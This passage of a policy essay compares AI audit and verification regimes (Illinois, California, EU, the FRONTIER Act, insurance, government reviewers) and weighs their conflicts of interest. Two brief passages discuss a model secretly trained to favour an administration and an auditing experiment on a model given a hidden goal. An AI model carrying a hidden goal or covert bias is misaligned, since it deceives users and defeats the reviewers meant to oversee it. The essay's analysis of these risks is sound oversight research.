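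If an Illinois auditor passes a developer that has broken the law, the state's Attorney General can still sue the developer. Only the Attorney General can sue, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the smallest company covered by the audit rule takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum first penalty. The penalties fall on the developer, so an auditor who was sincerely lenient has little to fear from them.

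The Act also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable. The reasonableness condition is important because good faith alone would excuse almost anyone engaged in motivated reasoning.

### California regulates the reviewers

California passed two laws on September 9, and neither requires developers to undergo a review. SB 813 creates a title, "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide how an auditor earns or loses the title. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the assessed company may pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The auditor must report to the state every year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding,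 but doesn't have to publish its audits.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes how earlier versions of the bill would have protected developers in lawsuits if their systems passed certification. At first, a developer sued over harm from a certified system could have used the certificate as a defence. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

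Dropping the liability shield makes a false pass less harmful. With the shield, a lenient auditor could have given a developer some protection from claims by people its system injured, which is worth far more than good publicity. But developers now have little reason to seek a demanding voluntary review.

The bill's audits also became narrower. In the July version, auditors would have judged whether a system's remaining risk was acceptable for its purpose, using an "advanced safety standard" set by a state commission. The audits defined in the final law cover only the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

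The second law, AB 1405, is stricter about conflicts of interest. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct these compliance audits in California without registering with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't check their own work, and nobody may work on an audit while seeking or negotiating a job with the company, or if they held a job there in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

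These rules would forbid job discussions like those one METR evaluator had with Anthropic during an assessment. They probably would not have applied to that assessment, though, because METR was studying the pace of research rather than compliance with state law. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law has no such period, so an auditor can begin job discussions the day after the audit ends.

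AB 1405 also requires auditors to list material gaps in the evidence or access they had. The auditor gives the report to the company and nobody has to publish it, so many readers who would find this list useful may never see it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. The state can remove the auditor from the register, after giving them a chance to correct the problem, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

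Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him in November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and whether to set standards for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state Assembly who worked on both laws, told the station that evaluators admit they are careful because they want companies "to let us back in". She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent reviews done for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. Both could be right, because a legal duty would make it harder for a developer to punish a reviewer by ending reviews, but it can't make the developer's engineers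 volunteer what they know.

### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, a company that signs must test for severe risks itself and also have qualified outside evaluators do so. The company chooses the evaluators and reports the results to the European AI Office.

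Under the code's two main exceptions, a developer can skip the outside evaluators if it shows that a model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exception depends on the kind of comparison that Boeing made when it presented MCAS as a change to an old function. The second makes sense while there are few evaluators, but it also gives a developer a reason not to look very hard. The developer still has to justify either exception to an office that can investigate and fine it under the AI Act.

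The White House accord of September 29 is much weaker because it has no legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored it would risk only its reputation and its standing with the president.

| Rule | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer must establish | Who publishes | After a false pass |
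|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Whether the developer follows the Act and its own framework | Developer, with redactions | The state can fine the developer for the violation |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants a review | Usually the developer | Whether internal controls meet state law | Nobody has to | The auditor can lose its title; the audit doesn't decide a lawsuit |
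| California AB 1405 | Developer | Usually the developer | The same, with any gaps in access | Nobody has to | The state can remove the auditor from the register |
| EU code | Developer | Not specified | How the model performs in tests for severe risks | Developer, in summary; the AI Office gets more | The AI Office can investigate and fine the developer |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Unclear | Unclear | No legal penalty |

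Under every rule in the table, the developer probably picks its own reviewer. The rules against result-based fees are useful, but none introduces the random assignment or back-checks that worked in Gujarat.

### Licensing competing verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in the House in July, would go further than the state laws. It would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers to audit how they manage risk. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that these verifiers would also answer to federal overseers. An earlier draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also had a part on independent verification. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill. In September Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, was still calling for a committee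 vote.

The idea behind it comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that it believes can achieve it. Each developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcome.

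This approach has real advantages. Officials usually understand the newest models less well than specialists do, and a detailed rule can be out of date by the time it takes effect, while a private regulator could change its tests within a week. Fathom, which Freedman runs, turned a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation and backed SB 813. LawAI counts that bill as a failure, but LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that it was signed on September 9, in the version without the liability shield. Connecticut's AI law, enacted in the spring, sets up a multi-year trial in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

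LawAI's objection is that verifiers compete for the approval of the companies they check. More competition can make this worse even if every verifier is honest and fairly good. Suppose each one has a 90% chance of failing a particular dangerous system, and the developer can find out roughly what each would decide before it hires one. With three verifiers, the chance that at least one would pass the system is

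1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%,

and with ten it is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

If the verifiers use similar methods, they will tend to agree and the figures will be lower. But they would also provide less of the innovation that the market is supposed to bring.

The government can counter this by taking licences away from lenient verifiers, if it can identify them. For common harms, it could count complaints or accidents among each verifier's clients. But for a catastrophe that may never happen, a careless verifier and a careful one could have identical records for decades.

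### What competition did to car inspections

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied a market of this kind in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. Car owners choose the garage, and the state restricts what garages can charge, so they can do little to compete on price. They can still attract customers by passing cars that should fail.

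Across 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages, the garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. New garages seem to have used leniency to win their first customers.

Nobody retested all these cars, so the researchers inferred improper passes from unusually high pass rates. Cars near clusters of garages might also have been cleaner in ways the records didn't capture. But garages lost customers whose cars they failed, which fits leniency better than cleaner cars, and the rating agencies and the Gujarat auditors behaved similarly.

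An AI verifier might face even more pressure, because a verifier with three clients could lose a third of its income by failing one, whereas a garage that fails a car loses one of many customers. But journalists and rival verifiers are more likely to scrutinise a verdict on a famous AI model than one on a family car.

If a state fixed the fee for AI audits but still let developers choose their verifiers, verifiers would be unable to compete on price and could compete by being lenient instead. A fixed fee is therefore safer when someone other than the developer assigns the verifier.

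### Making an insurer pay for its mistakes

LawAI's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. A verifier that wrongly passes a system may lose some reputation, but an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims. Insurers therefore have a reason to inspect developers, demand better safeguards and charge more when the risk is high. A developer could still look for the most optimistic insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

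This worked for steam boilers. From the 1860s, American insurers inspected the boilers they covered, and boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to find out when its inspectors were missing something. Claims for AI catastrophes would be too rare to teach insurers much. Suppose five developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster every year. The probability of ten years without one would be

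0.999^50 ≈ 95%.

If the true risk were ten times higher, the chance of ten years without an incident would still be about 61%. An insurer that had priced the risk at a tenth of its real size would probably make money over those years.

A very large loss causes a different problem, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Say a disaster would cost $500 billion, the policy pays at most $5 billion, and a new safeguard would halve the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The safeguard would save society

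$500 billion × 0.0005 = $250 million

a year on average, but it would save the insurer only $2.5 million. If the safeguard cost $20 million a year, it would be well worth having, yet no insurer would cut the premium by enough to pay for it.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each operator buys private insurance up to a limit, and all operators contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more. The law also caps their total liability. A shared fund for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another, but a cap would leave victims or the public to bear any losses above it.

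An insurer's interest in finding risks also changes after an accident. Beforehand, it wants the developer to disclose every danger. Afterwards, it may save billions by arguing that the policy doesn't apply because the harm was an act of war or a customer caused it. Insurance also pays only if the developer is legally liable, and it can be hard to prove which model helped a criminal.

Compulsory insurance therefore seems most useful for harms that are serious but fairly common, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. Someone other than an insurer has to judge the risk of disasters too big for any insurer to pay for.

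### Government reviewers

A government reviewer doesn't depend on the developer for future fees, and can have legal powers that no private reviewer has. Anthropic's Amodei wants regulation of advanced AI to resemble the FAA's control of aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a release. The regulator could then use that power when a developer can't show that its system is safe.

The FAA let a Boeing employee, acting on the agency's behalf, approve the company's misleading description of MCAS. An agency short of specialists has to rely on the companies it oversees for expertise, and AI developers can pay experts far more than a government can. Reviewers who expect to work for a developer later may go easy on it, whoever employs them now. An agency can also become too cautious, because the public blames it for a disaster it allowed but seldom notices a useful product it delayed.

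Politicians can weaken a review before it starts by shortening reviewers' access to a model. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. According to one consultant quoted by PPC Land, Trump put off signing the longer version after industry objected. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final order.

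Outsiders also can't easily judge a review that the government keeps secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the rules for these reviews. Some test results may have to stay secret, but keeping the rules secret is harder to justify.

The government can also have something to hide. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, consider a model that someone has secretly trained to favour the president's administration. The federal agencies able to test for this are part of the executive branch, so they have little reason to look for a model that favours their own superiors, though they would want to catch one that favoured its developer or a foreign power.

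The administration also has ways to make developers cooperate. It controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. In 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. A developer might bias its model without being asked, because it expects this to please officials. Dillingham and colleagues describe no case of this, so the danger is hypothetical, but a reviewer inside the executive branch would be badly placed to detect one.

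One proposal is to create a technical team that reports to Congress. The team would need more than the ability to question a model. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. Teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send it questions failed. A team in Congress would also depend on politicians for its budget. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

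A government could instead leave the reviews to private specialists but choose and pay them itself. Illinois's Act already lets a state agency charge large developers a share of the cost of running the law. Legislators could extend those fees to cover auditors' pay and assign auditors at random, as in Gujarat. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool the money for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Politicians could still pressure the agency over which auditors it accepts, but they would find it harder to pick a friendly auditor for a particular company if the agency published its list before the draw.
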